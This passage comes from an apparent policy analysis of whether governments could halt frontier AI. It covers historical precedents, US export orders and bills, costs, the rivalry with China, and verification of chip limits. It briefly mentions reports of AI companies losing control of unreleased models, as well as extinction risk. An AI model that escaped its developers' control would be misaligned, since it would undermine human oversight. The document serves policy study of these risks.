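But other biases make restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that people remember frightening new weapons and failed arms control, while proposals that nobody built end up in footnotes. Potter's sample contains only technologies that someone eventually invented, so it could not include any that people gave up for good. Mechanize's essay also relies on selected examples, including failed attempts to control printing presses, industrial machinery and encryption. The biases in the two directions need not cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

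A better study would start with a list of technologies made before anyone knew their outcomes, such as an old forecast. Researchers could then record which ones people built, which they tried to stop, and how long each halt held. This would keep researchers from choosing cases by outcome, though they would still have to judge which cases resemble AI.

### Possible, likely or lasting

Calling a halt "feasible" can mean at least three things: that nothing rules it out, that a serious attempt would probably succeed, or that the halt would last as long as its supporters wanted.

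The precedents are good evidence that a halt is possible. One genuine case refutes the idea that nobody can ever stop valuable work, so it doesn't matter here that the total number of cases is unknown. Recombinant DNA research is such a case, at least for a pause of seven months. AI could still face an obstacle that the biologists did not, so the precedent removes a general objection without proving that a halt to AI would work.

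Claiming that a halt is likely would require knowing how often comparable attempts have succeeded, and nobody knows this. Heninger thinks that effective bans result from a concerted effort and do not happen by default. Someone who put the chance of success at zero should raise it after seeing the lists, but the lists do not contain enough evidence to choose between 5 percent and 50 percent.

The record gives the weakest support to the claim that a halt to AI would last. The halts that held for decades mostly involved technologies with good substitutes or few buyers, such as the nuclear-powered bomber and the American supersonic airliner. When capable people still badly wanted to do the work, as with recombinant DNA and nuclear tests, the halts ended within months or a few years. The decades-long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines is an exception, but there a regulator had standing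 legal power to refuse the trials, and it is unclear how much money any company was giving up.

### Whether a delay would be enough

The two sides disagree less about delay than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a transformative technology may be possible and deny only that people can forgo it entirely. According to Heninger, Matthew Barnett had earlier argued that existing institutions might achieve a 50-year pause in AI research by steadily tightening regulation. Grace, on the other side, does not expect people to avoid advanced AI forever.

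 Both sides could therefore accept that AI might be delayed for decades and still arrive.

Many people who want to halt AI are asking for a pause. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, reports that some 68,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise proposes lifting a halt once there is justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and permitting more kinds of AI work as understanding improves. A ban that only delayed AI would satisfy these people if the delay lasted long enough to meet their conditions, though it would not satisfy anyone who wants the technology never to exist.

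Nobody knows how long it would take to meet those conditions. Grace thinks a delay of even a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly. Yudkowsky has been less satisfied with short delays, warning in a passage Grace quotes that if the leading developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for making AI safe, unless progress in computer hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

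The concern about software is easy to quantify. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years:

100,000 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1.7

At the fastest rate, it would take less than three years to get that low. A halt that banned only large training runs would therefore cover less and less of the dangerous work. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research too to restrain AI for more than a few months. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

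Heninger expects this problem to shrink during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries and progress in software would slow dramatically. This is plausible because the estimated rates come from years when investment was growing fast. But it would be less reassuring if existing AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

There is also little evidence that paused technologies usually catch up afterward. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for cases in which progress stopped and then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. A delay in AI might therefore last, although few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input, computing power, that can keep improving during a pause.

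Heninger says that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which makes it useful for thinking about a pause of 100 years but much less useful for one of 1,000 years. Heninger thinks a halt that long would need an institution that survives for a generation and persuades the next generation to keep it.

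## Who could order a halt to frontier AI and keep it in force

As of December 2026, no US statute expressly lets an official stop a company from training a more capable AI model. A president who wanted a halt would have to stretch an older law, persuade the companies to stop, or get a new law through Congress. The Trump administration has used an old export law and informal requests to restrict who can use finished models. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further.

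### What private funding takes away

Congress has no AI budget to cut as it cut the supersonic airliner's, because investors and customers pay for the work.

Disagreement between the House and the Senate kept the airliner cancelled in May 1971. AI training is privately funded, so it would continue if only one chamber wanted to stop it. A bill to halt it would have to pass both chambers, and its supporters would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. It would then need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. People who want to halt AI are in much the same position as the British ministers who wanted to leave Concorde, because work continues during a deadlock.

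A grant agency such as the NIH has even less to withhold, because the leading AI companies do not depend on grants. Agencies could attach conditions to their contracts for AI services, but a company that objected could give up the contract.

Presidents Kennedy and Carter could cancel bombers because the government was paying for them and was the only likely customer. No president has that kind of control over an AI company's research program.

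The closest precedents are regulators that could forbid private work no matter who paid for it. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, and US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades. Both agencies already had legal authority over the activity and staff who understood it. A law on frontier AI would have to create most of that authority and expertise, and specify whether the regulator could stop training or only the release of a finished model.

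### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter told the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic took both models offline days after unveiling them.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. An article in Just Security identified the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible. A Harvard Law Review blog essay expressed more doubt,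 partly because the letter covered the models instead of particular outputs, and because the department had previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

The order was quick partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order was also easy to relax. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that two weeks later the department dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The FAA's ban on supersonic flight has been much harder to undo because it is a formal regulation.

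Keeping foreign staff away from a model might slow work on its successor, but the order did not forbid training, and the American staff could keep working. The order is therefore good evidence that the government can make a private AI company obey within hours, but weak evidence that it could lawfully stop one from doing research for a year.

The administration has since relied on less formal pressure. An executive order in June set up a process for examining the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, but OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers officials had approved, at the administration's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power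 from the companies to the government. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the government had not published its framework or said which models it covered.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The original version would have let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally part of the new version. Two stronger proposals followed: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs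 and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill that covers only emergencies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate outline for legislation in November.

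| Proposal | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown bill | Order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Proposed in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Before Congress |
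| SAFE AI Act | Block releases, issue emergency halt orders and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's outline | Block risky training and impose a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Essay |

The power to block releases is not enough to halt development midstream. A company barred from selling its newest model would lose revenue, but it could keep training and use the model internally to help develop the next one. The SAFE AI Act would regulate development more directly by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as public use. The regulator could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or of the resources used to build them, within set limits. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

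Amodei rejects a general pause, but a halt would need the same legal power to block a training run. The outline also includes a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Each of these pauses would be less than half as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium, and work would be easy to restart because the teams would stay together. Amodei stops short of a longer halt partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs, without really arguing for it.

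Any of these powers would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a required review would have little force until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could keep pace with every frontier release. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the testing faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The NIH's experience with gain-of-function research supports the concern about independence, since its staff relied heavily on assurances from the organization they were funding.

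A halt that Congress wrote into law could last longer than one an official ordered under powers granted by law. The SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A new administration could lift the secretary's order as easily as Reagan revived the B-1. If the statute prohibited certain training until developers met a stated condition, ending the ban early would take another act of Congress, so deadlock would keep the halt in place.

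None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee this summer is close to passing. As of mid-September, none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

### Restraint by agreement

Most of the AI employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 could not halt frontier AI development themselves, because their employers decide what to train. The letter called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers have some leverage, since companies compete hard for skilled researchers and would suffer if many refused to work on a project, but the signers did not threaten to refuse.

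Company executives can stop training, at least until their boards or investors object. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. It dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in a public statement in November, according to The Next Web. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic has published no test for when that promise would apply, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 were likewise free to decide when to resume.

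A joint halt would reduce the fear of losing ground to competitors, but it raises an antitrust problem that the biologists did not face. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Within days, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.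 A law requiring all the companies to stop would largely avoid the problem, because they would be following an order and would not need an agreement with each other.

Governments have brokered two broader agreements. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on September 29. Amodei says it encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

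Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call does not name any AI work that its signers must stop, unlike the Berg letter, which named the experiments that scientists should put off. It could still help a later halt by giving governments earlier warning of trouble.

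Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits.

### The case against giving anyone this power

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its biggest companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome costly rules because they can afford audits and lawyers that would ruin a small competitor.

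Some evidence supports this suspicion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

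But these critics want different things. Karpf and Hashim object to companies writing their own rules, and stronger rules written by Congress would meet much of that objection. Congress can also limit the burden on small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act set requirements according to a developer's size. A long halt would make the capture problem harder. If nobody could train a better model, the current leaders would keep selling the best ones available, so whoever wrote the rules would have to decide whether competitors could catch up.

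Government officials can also misuse a power to stop AI. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the June restrictions met swift opposition. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. An official acting under an unpublished order could favor one company over another without having to explain why. Requiring written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though appeals would slow the government down in an emergency. Amodei's objections to a full pause are that AI promises great benefits and that authoritarian states might build it first.

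### How long it takes to decide

Most past authorities took years to act, even after someone with influence had called for a halt:

| Halt | Early attempt or warning | Decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear aircraft | National Security Council votes to end it, April 1953 | March 1961 | Almost 8 years |
| US supersonic airliner | House members try to cut its funds, October 1963 | March 1971 | More than 7 years |
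| Recombinant DNA | Pollack urges Berg to stop, June 1971 | July 1974 | 3 years |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientists disclose the ferret experiments, 2011 | October 2014 | About 3 years |
| Nuclear tests | Eisenhower offers to suspend tests, August 1958 | October 1958 | 10 weeks |

Delay did little to weaken the case for stopping either aircraft, because neither was ready to enter service. AI changes much more over a similar period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A campaign as long as the one against the airliner, begun at the start of those four years, would be barely halfway through.

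Congress can draft bills quickly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. Passing and applying a law takes longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would be available almost immediately. Even if each new model had to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor, up to six such steps could fit into those 18 months, or fewer once training time is included.

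Automated AI research could shorten the time available further. When people do the research, progress depends partly on how many skilled researchers a company can hire. A model that does the same work can run in many copies at once and around the clock, and if it helps to build a better researcher, the next round may go faster still. Suppose that one new generation of models took twelve months to build and that each generation halved the time needed for the next. The first four would take:

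12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months

If one generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, a law that took 18 months to pass would arrive after two generations, and a law that took 23 months would arrive after four. The halving is only an assumption. Experiments take time, and companies have a limited number of chips to run them on, so progress might speed up much less. But even a modest acceleration would mean more progress during each month of political delay.

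Governments also have to notice a danger before they can decide how to respond. Pollack learned of the tumor-virus plan because Mertz described it openly during a course. AI companies keep many of their newest models private, and ARI complains that the companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of some unreleased ones. Evaluators inside the companies could warn officials earlier if they were free to report what they saw.

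*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the 2025 paper on conditions for lifting a halt, recommends creating the laws and institutions needed to restrict AI before governments decide to use them. This is a sensible response to slow legislatures, because Congress could debate the powers in advance and an official would then only have to decide whether the conditions for using them had been met. Political support would still be necessary, since conditions set in advance were not enough to stop the supersonic airliner.

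## What stopping frontier AI would cost, and how rivals bear on it

A government with clear legal power to halt frontier AI would still have to decide whether the benefits of a halt outweighed the drawbacks. That decision was easier for the nuclear-powered bomber and the supersonic airliner, which had cost a great deal and earned nothing. AI companies sell each model while they build the next, so a halt would interrupt a fast-growing business. Officials would also worry about what China might do during a halt.

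### Revenue and investment

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). By November its run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was $81 billion, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested, Mills (2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. According to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026.

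Investment is larger still. Nine American and Chinese cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to a forecast in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Four of them, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Not all of the money is for AI, but at this year's rate the nine companies spend as much in five days as the United States spent on the nuclear-powered bomber in fifteen years.

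The business still depends on investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company's prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, reportedly to raise about $100 billion, while investors were growing nervous about how much money was going into AI. If they lost confidence, much of the work could stop without any government order, but it could also resume as soon as they changed their minds.

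Most proposals for a halt would let companies keep selling their existing models, so they would lose growth first. They signed many of their contracts expecting that growth. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion, The Straits Times reports, which is about eleven years of its revenue at November's rate. A government that ordered a long halt would have to let companies out of such contracts, compensate them, or accept that some companies would fail. Congress faced a much smaller version of this problem in 1971, when it paid to close down the supersonic airliner program.

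AI companies' existing revenue might shrink too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. If no company could release a better model, competitors would catch up with the leaders and push prices down further. Lower prices would help customers, so the economy would lose less than the AI companies would.

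Stopping frontier AI is likely to become more disruptive and politically harder the longer governments wait. *The Closing Window* warns that businesses, armed forces and individuals may come to depend on AI, and that AI companies will gain political influence as they grow. By contrast, fewer people needed the nuclear rocket as time went on.

### Whether anything could take its place

The closest substitute for the next AI model is the current one. A company that already uses AI to write software could keep doing so during a halt, although it would give up whatever a better model might have added.

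Narrower AI could provide some of the remaining benefits lost by stopping frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a worldwide halt, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It exempts systems built for a single application, such as self-driving cars. Other specialized systems might find drugs or forecast storms without being able to do much else.

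But ballistic missiles did the nuclear bomber's main job, and no collection of specialized systems does the main job of a general-purpose model, which is to handle tasks nobody planned for. For developers who want to automate scientific research, or a government that hopes to get a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, narrow AI is an even poorer substitute. The cost explanation therefore gives less reason to expect a halt to hold for AI than for the bomber.

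### Weighing catastrophe against lost benefits

Supporters of a halt reply that this accounting leaves out the largest risk of continuing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft treaty, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher if AI came to outperform people at every task.

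Opponents of a halt fear that it would sacrifice too much. Optimists hope that rapid AI progress could eliminate most cancers or deliver a century of technological advances in a decade. If they are right, some people whom better AI could have saved would die during a halt. The draft treaty concedes that it would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

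The comparison depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk, which is a different number from the risk itself. Suppose a halt lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, from 10 percent to 9, and that better AI could have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur worldwide each year:

8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million lives saved on average

80 million ÷ 6 million a year ≈ 13 years

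On these invented figures, a halt of up to 13 years would prevent more deaths than it caused. If the halt lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, that limit would fall to 16 months. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favor a halt, and benefits other than longer lives, which would count against one. Nobody has reliable values for any of these inputs, so people who accept the calculation can still reach opposite conclusions about a halt.

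A halt might not be worthwhile for a company even if it were clearly worthwhile for the world. Anthropic's shareholders receive the profits from its models, while everyone shares the risk. MIRI describes this as a collective action problem in which each developer expects the others to continue if it stops.

### What would survive a halt

Anyone who wanted to revive the nuclear rocket had to build a new engine, but an AI company that stopped training would still have its models, code and chips. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of a model's weights, because developers spread them across machines and save versions along the way. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

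Governments could deliberately make AI development harder to restart. One option discussed in the draft treaty is to decommission AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But people need chips to use existing AI, so the draft would let countries keep them and would rely on monitoring instead. This resembles Carter's cancellation of the B-1, which was less painful and easier to reverse because some of the aircraft survived.

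A less drastic option would be to stop making new chips. Barnett and colleagues, in their study of what a worldwide halt would require, argue that this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on research or existing chips. The delay would depend on how soon production stopped. In 2025 they expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

### How a limit on computing weakens

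The main cost of restarting would be the computing for the next training run, and this cost could fall during a halt as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years:

$1 billion ÷ 3^5 ≈ $4.1 million

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. The example assumes that research continues at the same pace and the price of computation stays the same. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

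The draft treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today could be trained with fewer than 10^22, and so without monitoring, in a little over four years. The draft would therefore let governments lower the limits, in addition to restricting research.

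Estimates of the rate differ so much that projecting any of them for five years is risky:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Cost of a $1 billion run after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for large runs, as calculated by Ho | 2.23-fold | $18 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | $4 million |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | $10,000 |
| MIRI's upper estimate, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | About $1 |

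The last figure is absurd, so a rate that high cannot last. The 60-fold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. It also gives 16-fold as an alternative reading of the same data. Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that all such estimates rest on limited data and questionable statistical assumptions. His own 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

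A limit on computing might also slow the research on algorithms that could undermine it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed various innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped. Earlier researchers had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates from other studies. Much of the rest seems to have come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so developers confined to small training runs would miss many of those gains.

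This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Ho points out that the study extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, and that it leaves out most of the effect of better training data. Existing large models can supply such data through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In an early example, a smaller model kept 97 percent of a larger one's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. The large models would survive a halt, so developers could keep using them to train others.

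### How far behind China is

Three recent measurements put the best models with downloadable weights three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how long open models took to match earlier leading scores. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Ergo, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* estimated that Chinese models were about four months behind and found them drastically cheaper to use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These comparisons use released models, so the gap inside the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

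If the United States stopped developing frontier AI, China could take more than three months to close a three-month gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from American models. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to distill. A company that got half its pace from the United States would take about six months to close a three-month gap, and its progress would stay slower after that.

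Nobody knows how much distillation helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials had an interest in blaming distillation because they were trying to restrict it.

Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips abroad. Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that one developer, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to those chips entirely. The six leading Chinese firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic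 together, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), but a government that considered AI vital could make up the difference.

MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. By these estimates, an American halt could allow time for safety work or negotiations, but it would not stop frontier AI for long. Open-weight models further limit what a halt could do, because no government can recall files that people around the world have already downloaded.

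### Whether fear of a rival drives the race

In the 1950s the Soviet Union and the United States each overestimated the other's nuclear aircraft, and supporters of each program used the supposed threat to keep it going. People make similar arguments about AI, as Amodei does in objecting to a full pause. According to the draft treaty, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed others would build superintelligence without him.

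A false report like the 1958 story about a Soviet nuclear bomber would be harder to sustain today, because anyone can test released Chinese and American models on the same questions and download open models to study them. Public benchmarks can still mislead, since developers can train models to do well on particular tests. They also don't cover secret military projects or unreleased company models.

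Better information does not necessarily calm a race. An accurate account of the Soviet nuclear aircraft would have reassured Washington because the aircraft did not work, but accurate benchmarks show that Chinese AI models work and are close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can also increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

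OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other for customers, so they would have reasons to hurry even if no Chinese company existed. An agreement with China would remove one argument against a halt but leave most of the commercial pressure in place.

### What rivals could verify

Without a substitute like the missiles that replaced the nuclear bomber, governments would probably want proof that their rivals had stopped. The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones and monitors how their owners use them. Owners would have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. To check the limits on research, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers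 and use their intelligence agencies.

Barnett and colleagues graded how ready such measures were in 2025. High readiness meant no technological hurdles, medium meant significant work remained, and low meant no working prototype existed.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers | High |
| Periodic inspection of data centers | High |
| Shutting down chip factories in a way rivals can confirm | High |
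| Gathering chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Chips that prove their own location | Low |
| Controls built into chips to limit what they run | Low |

Some of the monitoring tools that would reduce the economic cost of a halt are the least developed. Inspectors can confirm that a data center has no power, but it is much harder to prove to a rival that nobody is training a new model in a data center that still serves customers. *The Closing Window* says that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would also end the economic benefits of existing AI.

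Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that verification was a dominant theme. One of them, by Mauricio Baker, argues that the difficulty of verification could fall to levels nuclear inspectors have handled, provided governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A leaked model also has no close nuclear equivalent, since people can copy it indefinitely.

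Politics may be a bigger obstacle than detection. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the late 1940s, would have given an international body control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a halt to AI development the same way if American companies were ahead at the time. American officials could object that a halt would give up the chance to extend their country's lead. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do.

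Both countries would hesitate to admit inspectors to military data centers. The START treaties on nuclear arms are somewhat encouraging, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can identify missiles and warheads more easily than a forbidden training run.

Some critics also fear that a government able to monitor chips and researchers would use that power against its citizens. MIRI accepts that this could happen but considers the alternative worse, because a successful race might leave superintelligence under the control of as few as one to ten people. Limits on what inspectors may collect would reduce the risk of government abuse but make cheating easier.

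### What makes a halt easier

The supply of hardware for frontier AI is unusually concentrated. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and circuit-printing machines. New chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature, so a country cut off from this supply chain could not quickly replace it. Biologists in 1974 used cheap equipment that offered no comparable point of control.

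Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Satellites can photograph them, and their electricity use is hard to disguise. Only a few companies lead the field, most of them in the United States and China. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it. If a government secretly recruited many of the best researchers, someone might notice they were gone.

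These advantages could fade. *The Closing Window* reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that companies keep publishing ways to spread one training run across several sites. It recommends encouraging small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. Those customers could still use AI, and the chips would stay in large data centers where governments can find them.
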